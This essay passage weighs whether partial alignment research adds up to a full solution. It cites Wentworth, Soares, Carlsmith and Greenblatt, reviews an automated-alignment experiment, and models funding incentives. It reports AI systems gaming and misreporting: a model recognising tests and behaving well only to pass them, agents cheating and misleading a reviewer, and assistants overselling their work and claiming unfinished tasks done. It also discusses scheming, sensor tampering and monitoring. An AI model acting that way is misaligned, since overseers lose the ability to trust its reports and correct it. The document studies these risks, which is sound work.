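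Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for something close to this in their book on superhuman AI. As *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises their argument, an AI might appear to follow instructions at first and then pursue any of a huge number of goals, most of them incompatible with human survival. They argue that training can't rule this out, because it never gives the system the options it will have once it is powerful. The essay partly agrees but says this doesn't justify their confidence. It suggests that things could go well if, for example, people build an AI successor to human researchers that is aligned robustly enough to deal with the remaining problems. In that case, an incomplete solution could be worth nearly as much as a full one.

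Evidence from the past two years fits the gradual view fairly well. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former Redwood Research employee, who has written that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, since models are so expensive to build and progress has been so smooth. The same article quotes Greenblatt, who is more worried, as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". He has also written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. That figure is his judgement, and it includes the benefits of coordination as well as better techniques.

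The gradual view doesn't always favour more partial work, though. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought that current strategies would be enough and that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research. If he is right, the chance of a good outcome is already high, and further progress would raise it by only a few percentage points.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, is less reassuring. It reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes. This can happen even if every technique helps. On the logistic curve, x measures progress relative to difficulty, so it falls when the problem gets harder faster than the methods improve. The essay also predicts that progress will come from many rounds of experiments on honesty,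 monitoring and instruction following, rather than from a single missing idea. This is closer to Shah's picture than to a plan that depends entirely on C.

A serious limitation of these observations is that nobody has yet tested alignment on a system able to take control. Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view also expects today's failures to be survivable and today's techniques to help. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that developers can already work on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing superhuman systems, by trial and error. But he too sees some risk that methods will stop working when AI becomes powerful enough to take over.

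Developers can misread their own progress even on present models. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This correction was only partial, so the true rate may have been higher.

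The case is some evidence for Shah's second exception, that people may be unable to tell which changes are improvements. It is also evidence that a partial result can help, because the researchers exposed a false reading despite having a very incomplete understanding of the model. Such corrections may not keep working. In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* said that models did not yet show very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others, and called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. It added that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. This finding about early 2026 models could go out of date within months.

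The size of the steps between models matters too. *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, a review of the debate over whether AI capabilities could suddenly outrun alignment, argues that small steps let developers learn from each generation and add whatever they find missing from its training. It concedes that this argument might not hold if AI systems improve themselves, especially with no human involved. Shah told Wiblin that he expects capabilities to keep growing smoothly relative to the computing power and labour used, even if they grow very fast in calendar time. But he thinks a model's inclination to misbehave could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects on it. If so, a safeguard's success with one model would be weak evidence that it will work with the next.

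The gradual view therefore looks right for systems that can't take control, but for those that can, there is little evidence either way. If the imaginary team's lie detector catches half of the lies told by present models, it is worth having because developers can fix the problems it finds and try again. The same detector might catch nothing from a superhuman system that knew about it and could learn to avoid it. It could also do harm if a developer took a clean result as permission to go ahead.

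## Can partial results be carried into a later full solution?

A detector that catches nothing from a superhuman system might still help if somebody later made it part of a method that worked. Many people who do incremental research count on something like this. In most sciences, later teams can build on earlier results. But a partial result carries over only if it fits the eventual solution, and nobody knows yet what a full solution to alignment will look like.

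### Roads that nobody takes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this point in *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (February 2025), with a story about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. One friend takes on the central question of how to cover most of the distance, and works out that they should use Interstate 5, which runs inland. While she is thinking, the others try to help, and one of them finds a correct route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo. This looks like progress because both places lie between the two cities, but they are near the coast, so the friends will never use the route.

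Wentworth's lesson is that anyone who works on a side problem before the central one is solved should make sure the answer will fit whatever solves the central one. This requires more than checking the answer carefully on its own. The friend with the Monterey directions believed he had completed a stage of the journey, and he needed to know something about the rest of the route to find out that he was wrong.

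Wentworth allows two exceptions. The first is help that is useful on any route, such as filling the tank. In alignment, the equivalent might be software that makes experiments quicker to run. The second is a subproblem that every route shares. If the hotel in Los Angeles is on a street with only one entrance, a friend who finds that entrance has solved part of the problem, whichever motorway the others choose.

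He intends his own research to be an example of the second exception. Wentworth studies abstraction, the way a mind reduces a complicated world to concepts such as "tree". His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to many of the same concepts. If that is true, and if researchers could describe the common form of these concepts mathematically, people building interpretability tools would know what to look for inside an AI system. Someone hoping to find the part of a system that searches for plans, and point it at a better goal, would know how to express that goal in the system's own terms. Wentworth came to the subject through the theory of agents, but he expects a solution to help with these more incremental strategies too. He thinks most of the foundational progress that matters comes from subproblems like this, which are obstacles to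 many approaches at once.

It is hard to know whether a subproblem really is shared. The friends can see that every route ends at the hotel, but nobody has a list of the possible solutions to alignment. The claim that every solution needs a theory of abstraction is therefore partly a guess about solutions no one has thought of. It may be a good guess, but the person who worked on Monterey was also guessing.

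### A 65% bet on the motorway

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Wentworth that many fields advance through small parts that turn out to be compatible, citing deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The example is a good one because, over the past decade, separate groups have improved the training algorithms, the layout of the networks and the data, mostly without waiting for one another, and a developer can combine many of these improvements in a single system.

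Wentworth's argument can accommodate this example. Deep learning researchers already know the basic approach, since nearly all of them train large networks by gradient descent. They can add a new component to an existing system and see within days whether it improves performance. Alignment researchers can do the same with present models, but they have no superhuman system to test the component in. So the example fully supports Greenblatt only if the eventual solution will extend today's methods, and much of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether it will.

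Another commenter, Ruby, objected that the friends needn't be certain of the route. If someone is 65% confident that the route will follow a particular road, planning the details of that road can be a reasonable bet. This limited point seems clearly right. Suppose a piece of work saves ten hours only if the route follows that road. At 65% confidence, it saves 6.5 hours on average, which is more than work that would save six hours on any route. The friend who bets also starts at once instead of waiting until somebody has solved the central problem.

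On Wentworth's terms, though, a well-founded 65% is a great deal of progress on the central problem, and the Monterey friend had nothing like it. The figure falls quickly if a result depends on several guesses. A tool might be useful only if future AI systems are neural networks of the present kind, represent their goals in a readable form, and keep that form as they learn. If each condition has an independent 65% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 27%. A researcher whose work fits only one of ten equally plausible routes should expect a tenth of the saving it would bring if that route were certain.

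So Wentworth and his critics could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what to work on. Greenblatt doubts that there is a central problem of the kind the story requires. In the comments on Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he wrote that he doesn't really accept the question of what work is "necessary" for solving alignment, and that he thinks instead of a long list of things that would help. He guessed that doing a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research very well, at the right time and with powerful AI systems to experiment on, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The other commenter replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the items on the list would tend to succeed or fail together. If that is because they all depend on one unsolved problem, then there is a central problem.

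Whether partial results can be carried into a later full solution seems to be the main point still in dispute. Neither Wentworth's road trip story nor Greenblatt's deep learning example can settle it, because the story assumes that there is one central decision, and the example comes from a field in which people had already made that decision.

### Methods that break on the way up

Even a partial result that fits the right kind of system may stop working as the system improves. Soares argued in July 2022 that most alignment plans miss the hard part for this reason. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise to a wide range of new problems while its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn and thinks it will probably break many of the system's earlier alignment properties.

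Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, and for most of history their instincts served that purpose. Then people became capable enough to invent birth control. Much of the change in their abilities had come from culture and textbooks rather than natural selection. Soares likewise expects an AI system to gain many of its abilities from sources other than the training meant to shape its goals.

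Soares applies this to a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Developers would train a second system to read the first one's knowledge and report any sign that the first was considering deception, then use those reports to train the deception away. He compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scanners might work very well for vision and hunger, all the way up to primates, and then have to be used on a creature that has invented language and is thinking about abstract mathematics. If the second system doesn't keep up with the first, its reports become useless just when people need them. If it does keep up, it has gone through the same jump, and somebody has to make sure that it, too, is still honest.

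Success on today's models therefore can't show that a method has staged value. The developers also need some reason to think it would keep working after the jump in capabilities. Soares found that nearly all the work he reviewed lacked such a reason, including Truthful AI. He agrees that truthfulness would be a good property to have, but asks why it should hold up any better than other good properties.

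He viewed Wentworth's work on abstraction more favorably. He thought it was a real attempt at the hard problem, because success would help people identify an AI system's concepts even after its way of thinking had changed, but he doubted that it would succeed. A funder should probably judge separately whether a project is aimed at the right problem and whether it is likely to succeed.

Soares still endorses work on other real problems and says that humanity should put more effort into interpretability. But he expects interpretability mainly to make some other plan more effective, and that plan doesn't exist yet, so it falls under Wentworth's first exception. For interpretability to solve the hard problem by itself, he thinks, the tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the jump, the system would have to be one that people could aim, and the tools would have to give people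 enough understanding to aim it. He is sceptical of all three.

Soares presented this as a summary of his views rather than a full argument, and he warned that he was answering imagined versions of his colleagues, whom he might have misunderstood. Whether partial results carry over depends on how much changes from one system to the next. If abilities grow in small steps, as Shah expects, developers can repair a failing method as they go and keep using it in later systems. If a great deal changes between two consecutive systems, today's results may be of no use for the later one.

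### An AI that does the rest

One use of a partial result might avoid the compatibility requirement altogether. If people could align an AI system just well enough for it to do alignment research, their method wouldn't need to be part of the full solution or work on more capable systems. It would only have to work until the system found a better one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP", a term he borrows from Leike. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here the job is to perform every intellectual task in alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to work out by themselves how to align a superintelligence, but he now thinks this was the wrong question.

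An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and finish the job with its help. People might also be able to build an MVP even if they can't build an aligned superintelligence directly. If both routes are possible, going through the MVP is probably faster, because the later work would have far more researchers than humanity can supply. Companies already expect to develop AI capabilities this way, by automating more and more of the research instead of designing a superintelligence by hand.

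The MVP could still be hard, and only slightly easier than the full problem. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but accepts that this is disputable. He also lists several ways to fail even with a willing AI system. The main one is that people may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. They check some work by looking at whether a number went up. They check what he calls normal science through experiments, predictions and mathematical proofs, and humanity has a fairly good record of judging it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they have little to go on except thinking about it, and the record is much worse. Alignment includes a lot of normal science and some conceptual research. Carlsmith's plan is to automate the normal science first, then have the AI researchers run a huge number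 of experiments on ways of checking the rest. They could test, for instance, whether AI assistants help people judge arguments they couldn't judge alone. He is unsure how far this can go. It seems hard to him to get people who do small paid tasks online to evaluate new work in string theory, however much help they have.

People could still check an alignment MVP's work and step in when they saw a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. If no MVP is possible, he thinks more limited automated research could still help by producing evidence of the danger.

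### A client who can't read the drawings

Wentworth had already objected to plans of this kind in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can do this, but the client takes this to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, and that improving the expert doesn't help much if the client doesn't know what to ask for.

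The real situation may be worse than the one in the video, where the expert is competent and honest. A client who doesn't understand the subject can't reliably pick out such an expert. Similarly, human graders can't reliably train an AI to do expert work on alignment if they can't recognise that work. Trial and error also stops working if the client can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

Wentworth's example is similar to the imaginary team's lie detector. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss therefore trusts the answer. That is a mistake even though the tool's reading was correct, because a model that is only predicting text hasn't evaluated whether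 the plan is good.

A later reviewer of the post thought it was uncharitable to the plans it attacked, which depend mainly on the hope that checking an idea is easier than having it. The reviewer pointed out that if this were mostly false, even someone who had fully solved alignment could never convince the people who needed to know. That seems a strong reply to the claim that an ignorant client gains nothing. It is a weaker reply to the fear that the client will miss something important, because people are much better at checking a flaw that an AI points out than at checking its assurance that there are no others.

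*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect more undetected errors from AI systems doing research than from human researchers. Training an AI to produce work that reviewers approve of removes only the mistakes they notice. The remaining mistakes may not look like human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. The errors are also likely to be correlated, since many copies of a system share weights (the internal numbers learned in training) and training data.

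The last of these matters a lot for anyone who hopes to make up for unreliable reviewers by using more of them. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that rises to nearly 20%. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that a safety assessment can go wrong in this way even if no piece of evidence in it is false, because the assessors have treated related findings as independent.

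Some early evidence suggests that the client's problem is real. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three sets of automated research runs at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read through the logs often came away with the wrong impression. The agents also often misunderstood the spirit of an alignment task while raising their score on it. These are case studies at one organisation, and better logs might help. But the clients here were alignment researchers, and people with less expertise may do worse.

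Wentworth's remedy is for people to learn more about the difficult parts of alignment themselves. He expects this to "degrade well", because a client who understands a bit more will usually catch a few more errors, even without becoming an expert. So he too values some partial progress, namely people's understanding of the hard problem, which they can apply to whatever method comes next. He would rather have incomplete progress on the bottleneck than almost any amount of progress elsewhere.

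### Good enough to improve the next one

Clymer's post tries to answer this objection. He proposes training AI systems to improve their beliefs, with people grading how a system does this, such as whether it changes its mind in response to evidence or identifies the important uncertainties. The graders wouldn't need to know the right answers. To test the training, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the system rediscovered the main results since then. Clymer accepts that the proposal fails if the system is seriously misaligned to begin with. A commenter objected that people would find it hard to tell real care with evidence from a convincing imitation, so the client's problem would recur when people grade the system's reasoning.

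Greenblatt gave a fuller reply in *How do we more safely defer to AIs* (February 2026). He argued that the first AI systems to which people hand over the work can be imperfectly aligned and imperfectly wise, as long as they are good enough to build successors that are better aligned and wiser, and each later generation does the same. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference".

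Partial results can lead to a full solution only if alignment error shrinks over successive generations of AI systems. Suppose each generation passes on 80% of its error to the next. After ten generations, only about 11% of the original error is left. If each generation instead adds a fifth to the error, it is about six times as large after ten. The same starting error can lead to safety or disaster, so people most need to know whether it will shrink or grow. They also need the first generation to be good enough that nothing irreversible happens before the improvements arrive.

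Greenblatt would hand over the work to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects weaker systems to be easier to supervise and less likely to scheme. He estimates that these systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other sources of danger. But getting a good start is most of the problem, and in the post he mostly assumes that people have already ruled out scheming. He also says that a rushed hand-over would be hugely risky and that he would much prefer more time.

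Greenblatt takes Wentworth's concern seriously. Making the next generation trustworthy is an open-ended, conceptual task whose results people can't check well, and he says that getting an AI to do it properly may be difficult. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how easy it is to reach. Two months later, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reported that the AI systems he used often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A system with those habits would make a poor first generation, because it would tell people that its successor was fine even if it wasn't.

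So the reply lowers the standard for the first AI researchers from "right about everything" to "good enough to improve its successor", but it doesn't show that people could tell whether an AI had met it. The lower standard still has some value, because people can start to test it on existing systems.

### Ten faults with a score

The best recent evidence on automated alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this experiment, mentioned earlier, AI agents worked on ten known faults and outscored 28 human researchers on the seven for which the humans had proposed ideas.

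For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results on a forum. They couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

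The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfection a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product of the results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would therefore score zero. This makes it harder to do well by learning the quirks of a single test.

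The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They closed 82% for deception. For all ten faults, the leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models at least 1.8 times the size. The trained models also did better in almost every case in a separate audit, where another AI invented new situations and talked to them over several turns.

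The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues explain, because the researchers submitted 30 ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. More surprisingly, thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the humans received $150.

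The headline results leave out that the model's score on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were small enough that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Each of the ten drops was within the margin of error, but ten in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. If alignment means doing what people intend, a method that makes a model less deceptive but worse at following instructions loses some of the alignment it gained.

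The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping it would score higher by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues report no methods that came from cheating, but caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

One further experiment comes closer to what Carlsmith and Greenblatt have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using around 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. A weaker system therefore did much of the measured work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve its score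 on the audit that produced these figures, so we can't infer from them how the model would do on a test that nobody had optimized for. The early version had also received some alignment training from people. And the two models were only two points apart on the index that Chen and colleagues used to measure capability, a far smaller difference than the jump that worries Soares.

These tasks mostly don't resemble the hard part of alignment, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. They wanted faults that public tests could measure, unlike problems such as supervising superhuman systems or finding out what a model knows, where people can't easily grade the result. When a test decides whether a fix works, a client who doesn't understand the research has much less to judge. The agents also mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of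 one known technique. This is useful engineering, and the kind of work to automate first under Carlsmith's plan, but it gives little sign of whether the agents could produce a new idea that people would have to judge without a score.

Some problems that can be scored also bear on the hard part. Anthropic's researchers argue, for example, that a general solution to the problem in the earlier weak-teacher experiment would help to train AI systems on problems whose results nobody can grade. Some of the ten faults matter in a similar way. An AI researcher that gives in to its client's opinions, hides its uncertainty or makes claims that its sources don't support will produce the sort of research that Wentworth fears. The agents closed 26%, 39% and 40% of the gap on those three faults, the lowest figures of the ten. The ranking is only rough, because the tests and models differed from fault to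 fault. But if automated research is going to be a stage on the way to a full solution, these three figures most need to improve.

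## How could intermediate payoffs draw researchers away from the hard part?

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests could score, and said so. A programme can also end up working on such problems without anyone choosing them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published two months before his story about the drive to Los Angeles, John Wentworth tried to explain how this happens.

Wentworth's sources for his claim about streetlighting include Soares's review of alignment plans. Even if Soares is right that most plans miss one particular problem, his review doesn't show why people chose those plans, and they may have had good reasons. So Wentworth explains how researchers could drift towards easy work, but he doesn't measure how many have.

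He is also writing about a whole field, and he blames much of the drift on how it recruits. In a single programme, planning for intermediate payoffs sometimes makes the drift worse, but in at least one respect it probably reduces it.

### Alice stops and Bob carries on

Wentworth imagines two people fresh from computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Bob spends his on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand much better why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere with it and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but his contribution to humanity's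 survival is very hard to measure.

Funding decisions could shift a field toward easier problems even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 people start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. Each year funders renew 80% of the people on the easy problem, who have outputs to show, and 20% of those on the hard one, who don't. After one year, 40 people remain on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. After two years, 32 and 2 remain, so 94% of the people still in the field work on the easy problem.

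Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. The funders in this example would produce the same 94% whether or not those problems were the right ones, so the popularity of easy work is poor evidence for or against its importance.

Now suppose that the people on the hard problem arrange to have something to show each year, and that this raises their renewal rate from 20% to 50%. After two years, 12 or 13 of them remain instead of 2. Here planning for intermediate payoffs weakens selection, but it takes time away from the hard problem. A researcher gets an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 funded years at a 20% renewal rate and 2 years at 50%. Researchers who spend less than 37.5% of their time on payoffs therefore do more work on the hard problem, on average, than those who refuse to produce any.

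By-products do best by this measure because they bring in the extra funding and take almost no time. Stages do at least as well if they satisfy the funder, since work on them is also work on the main goal. Even a substitute can be a net gain if it takes only a day a week.

But selection also happens among the projects within a programme. Suppose the imaginary interpretability team starts five detectors and five pieces of the complete account, and each year its managers renew 80% of the detectors and 20% of the pieces. After two years, detectors will make up 94% of the surviving projects. The team will still have its funding, but little of its work will be on the complete account. Stages offer some protection, though a manager who likes quick results may prefer a complete account of another tiny network to a first attempt at a larger one. That project would look like a stage but bring the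 team no closer to its goal.

Some hard problems also take longer than a researcher's funding is likely to last at any of these renewal rates. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions, and that one of Einstein's ideas took about ten years to develop. At a 20% renewal rate, the chance of ten renewals in a row is about one in ten million. At 80% it is still only 11%. Another commenter noted that it is hard for funders to decide whom to pay if good work has no visible results for years. A by-product can keep such a researcher employed, but it only shows the funder that they are competent, not whether the ten-year idea is any good.

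Wentworth's example has weaknesses. He says that Alice "correctly realized" that she had no traction, and that Bob made no progress on any likely bottleneck. A third commenter called this massively overconfident. Nobody has proved that a mixture of imperfect methods can't work for either problem, and people often give up on an approach at the first apparent obstacle. If Alice did that, she needed something narrower to try next, which a programme with well-chosen stages might have given her.

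A visible failure can also drive away people who never worked on the project. According to another commenter, when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like agent foundations was doomed. A failed programme may discourage fewer later researchers if it leaves a clear partial result or a clear account of what went wrong.

The AI researcher Leo Gao thought Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard. He argued that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed but said that in alignment, the bad work is also the work that spreads best. Gao replied that the same had long been true of AI itself. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone initially noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models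 improve as they get bigger.

This is a good defence of the field, but a weaker one of a single research programme. Hundreds of weak projects need not harm a field if a few stubborn people keep working on unfashionable problems. A programme with a dozen staff may have one or two such people, and if they leave, nobody there is working on the hard part.

### Carol meets a wall

Wentworth thinks selection can't be the whole explanation, because even newcomers who have not yet faced a funding decision tend to move towards easy problems. His example is Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the cameras and other sensors that people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, learn from the failure or train the system to avoid it. She briefly wonders whether any method could work without any accurate sensors.

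In Wentworth's view, this is the first time Carol has thought about the core of the problem. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin, and she turns back to something easier. He calls this "flinching away" and thinks she does it by reflex, before she has any reason for it.

Carol finds reasons for working on the easier problem after she has turned to it. She might add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without one. (Wentworth mentions a workshop where people trying to solve puzzle game levels on the first attempt apparently did the same thing very reliably.) She might say that the easier version should be useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Wentworth thinks she most often doesn't consider the question at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.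 He expects that if someone argued her out of one justification, she would soon offer another.

Two of these justifications are close to the official case for staged value. An intermediate payoff is meant to be useful progress, and the plan to build an alignment MVP relies on near-term systems to do the rest. In a programme that has planned for partial success, Carol doesn't need to invent an excuse because the grant proposal already contains one. Her colleagues won't notice that she has turned away from the problem, and she may not either. One person who has often told researchers that their work is insufficient reports that they seldom insist it will solve alignment, and instead say it is still valuable, perhaps as part of a larger solution. Planning for intermediate payoffs makes that answer easier to give, whether or not it is true.

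No answer from Carol could count against Wentworth's explanation that researchers flinch from the hard problem. A researcher who had thought about sensor tampering for a year and concluded it was hopeless for now would use the same words as one who had thought about it for ten seconds. Critics replied that solving a simplified version of a problem first is a standard technique with a very good record in complicated engineering, so long as somebody eventually solves the hard version. Another critic doubted that researchers flinch at all, since their community rewards people who point out new difficulties. Someone else insisted that they do, and recalled that people used to admit that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends. But people who say that have looked at the problem and decided not to work on it, so they are responding to rewards rather than flinching.

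Carol's later choices are better evidence than her reasons of whether she has been drawn away from the hard part. If she assumes that one sensor is reliable, solves that case and then drops the assumption, she is using a standard technique. If she instead moves on to a second easy case, and then a third, Wentworth is probably right about her.

Substitutes make avoidance worse because working on them doesn't require researchers to return to the original problem. Carol could spend years improving a lie detector without having to think about tampered sensors again. By-products make little difference, since she can release code she has already written without switching to another problem.

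A stage may make avoidance less likely. Wentworth says people who can see a foothold on a hard problem don't flinch from it. He thinks finding one usually takes about the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because people find footholds by noticing a resemblance to something they already understand. A good stage could give a foothold to someone with less training. For example, Carol could build a small simulation in which she knows the true state of everything, let an AI system tamper with one sensor, and look for some internal difference between the runs with tampering and the runs without it. This would be much easier than the real problem, but she would still be thinking about tampering.

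It is also possible that Carol couldn't get started because nobody had yet defined a problem she could work on. Critics of the essay point out that many of the supposed core problems are only observations about what people lack, such as "Nobody knows what is going on inside these networks." A researcher needs a more specific task, such as editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, and then can find out whether the edit worked. On this view, somebody has to turn the core problems into tasks like this before anyone can solve them, which is one reason to favour tractable problems.

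The same critics observe that theorists disagree about which problems are the core ones, so a researcher who refuses every distraction may spend a career on the wrong one. A programme that promises no intermediate payoffs can also favour the problems that are easiest to work on. As one critic understands it, MIRI thought in about 2012 that several problems needed solving, and it did a lot of decision theory because that was the problem it could best hire researchers for.

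These objections seem right to me only if someone also checks that the tractable problems are relevant, so a plan that rewards tractability alone is still dangerous.

Their authors mostly accept this condition. The one who defended prioritising by tractability added that doing so becomes a problem when people can't also prioritise by relevance.

Incremental work may also bring the hard part within reach. The argument is that nobody can yet see the first step toward a full solution, so researchers must do a lot of work that won't form part of it and keep checking whether they can now tackle the hard part. Some people who share Wentworth's complaint partly agree. One of them expects that the field would eventually solve the real problems by moving from one tractable problem to the next, but thinks this would take far too long. Wentworth said something similar about interpretability, which he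 regards as healthier than most of the field. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he told Gao that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as much time as they seem to have.

Much of this dispute is therefore about speed. If researchers expect a programme's easy work to bring the hard part within reach, they need a rough estimate of how long that will take, and someone has to check progress against it.

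### Paying for the work that shows

Carol turns away from the hard problem even though nobody pays her to. Rewards add a further pull, and economists have a standard model of it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to incentives. They noted that earlier theory, which treated pay as a way of both rewarding work and sharing risk, left this a puzzle.

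Their explanation is that most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on the test and less on things it doesn't cover, such as curiosity. Every hour a teacher spends encouraging curiosity now costs the teacher money, even though the school has not cut the reward for it. It may be better to pay a fixed salary and rely on the teachers' own wish to do the whole job well.

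In a very simple model, a researcher divides ten units of effort between an easy problem and a hard one in proportion to their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each problem gets five units. If a funder triples the reward for the easy problem and leaves the other unchanged, the easy problem gets 7.5 units and the hard one gets 2.5. Effort on the hard problem has halved, even if the funder wanted more work on both.

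If the chance of a full solution falls in proportion, from 5% to 2.5%, the dilution is 2.5 percentage points. That is more than the 1.9 points beyond which staging would stop being worthwhile in the earlier example, even with the more valuable of the two partial results.

Real researchers don't divide their time so mechanically, and some would work on the hard part for nothing. The full model allows for this. Suppose that the funder can measure only the easy work, that researchers do some hard work out of interest, and that nobody minds risk. The best reward for an extra unit of easy work is then

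b − kh

where b is the value of that unit, h is the value of a unit of hard work, and k is how many units of hard work the researcher gives up to produce it. The funder should pay what the easy work is worth, minus the worth of whatever it displaces.

Let b = 1 and h = 2. A by-product displaces almost no hard work, so k is close to 0 and the funder should reward it at nearly its full value of 1. If a substitute displaces half a unit of hard work, the best reward is 0. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is −1, so the funder should discourage it. k can be negative for a stage, because a researcher who has finished it finds the hard part easier and does more of it. At k = −0.25, the best reward is 1.5, which is more than the stage's own value of 1.

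The multitask model supports rewarding some intermediate payoffs generously, but it counts against rewarding them all alike, for instance by counting papers. To tell them apart, the funder needs to know k, and the model assumes that nobody can measure the hard work that k refers to. Researchers know more than the funder does, but once stages earn more than substitutes, they have a reason to describe all their work as stages.

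Rewards can also change k. If a funder starts counting how many outsiders use the imaginary team's inspection software, the extra work for those users can turn the software from a by-product of work on the hard part into a substitute for it.

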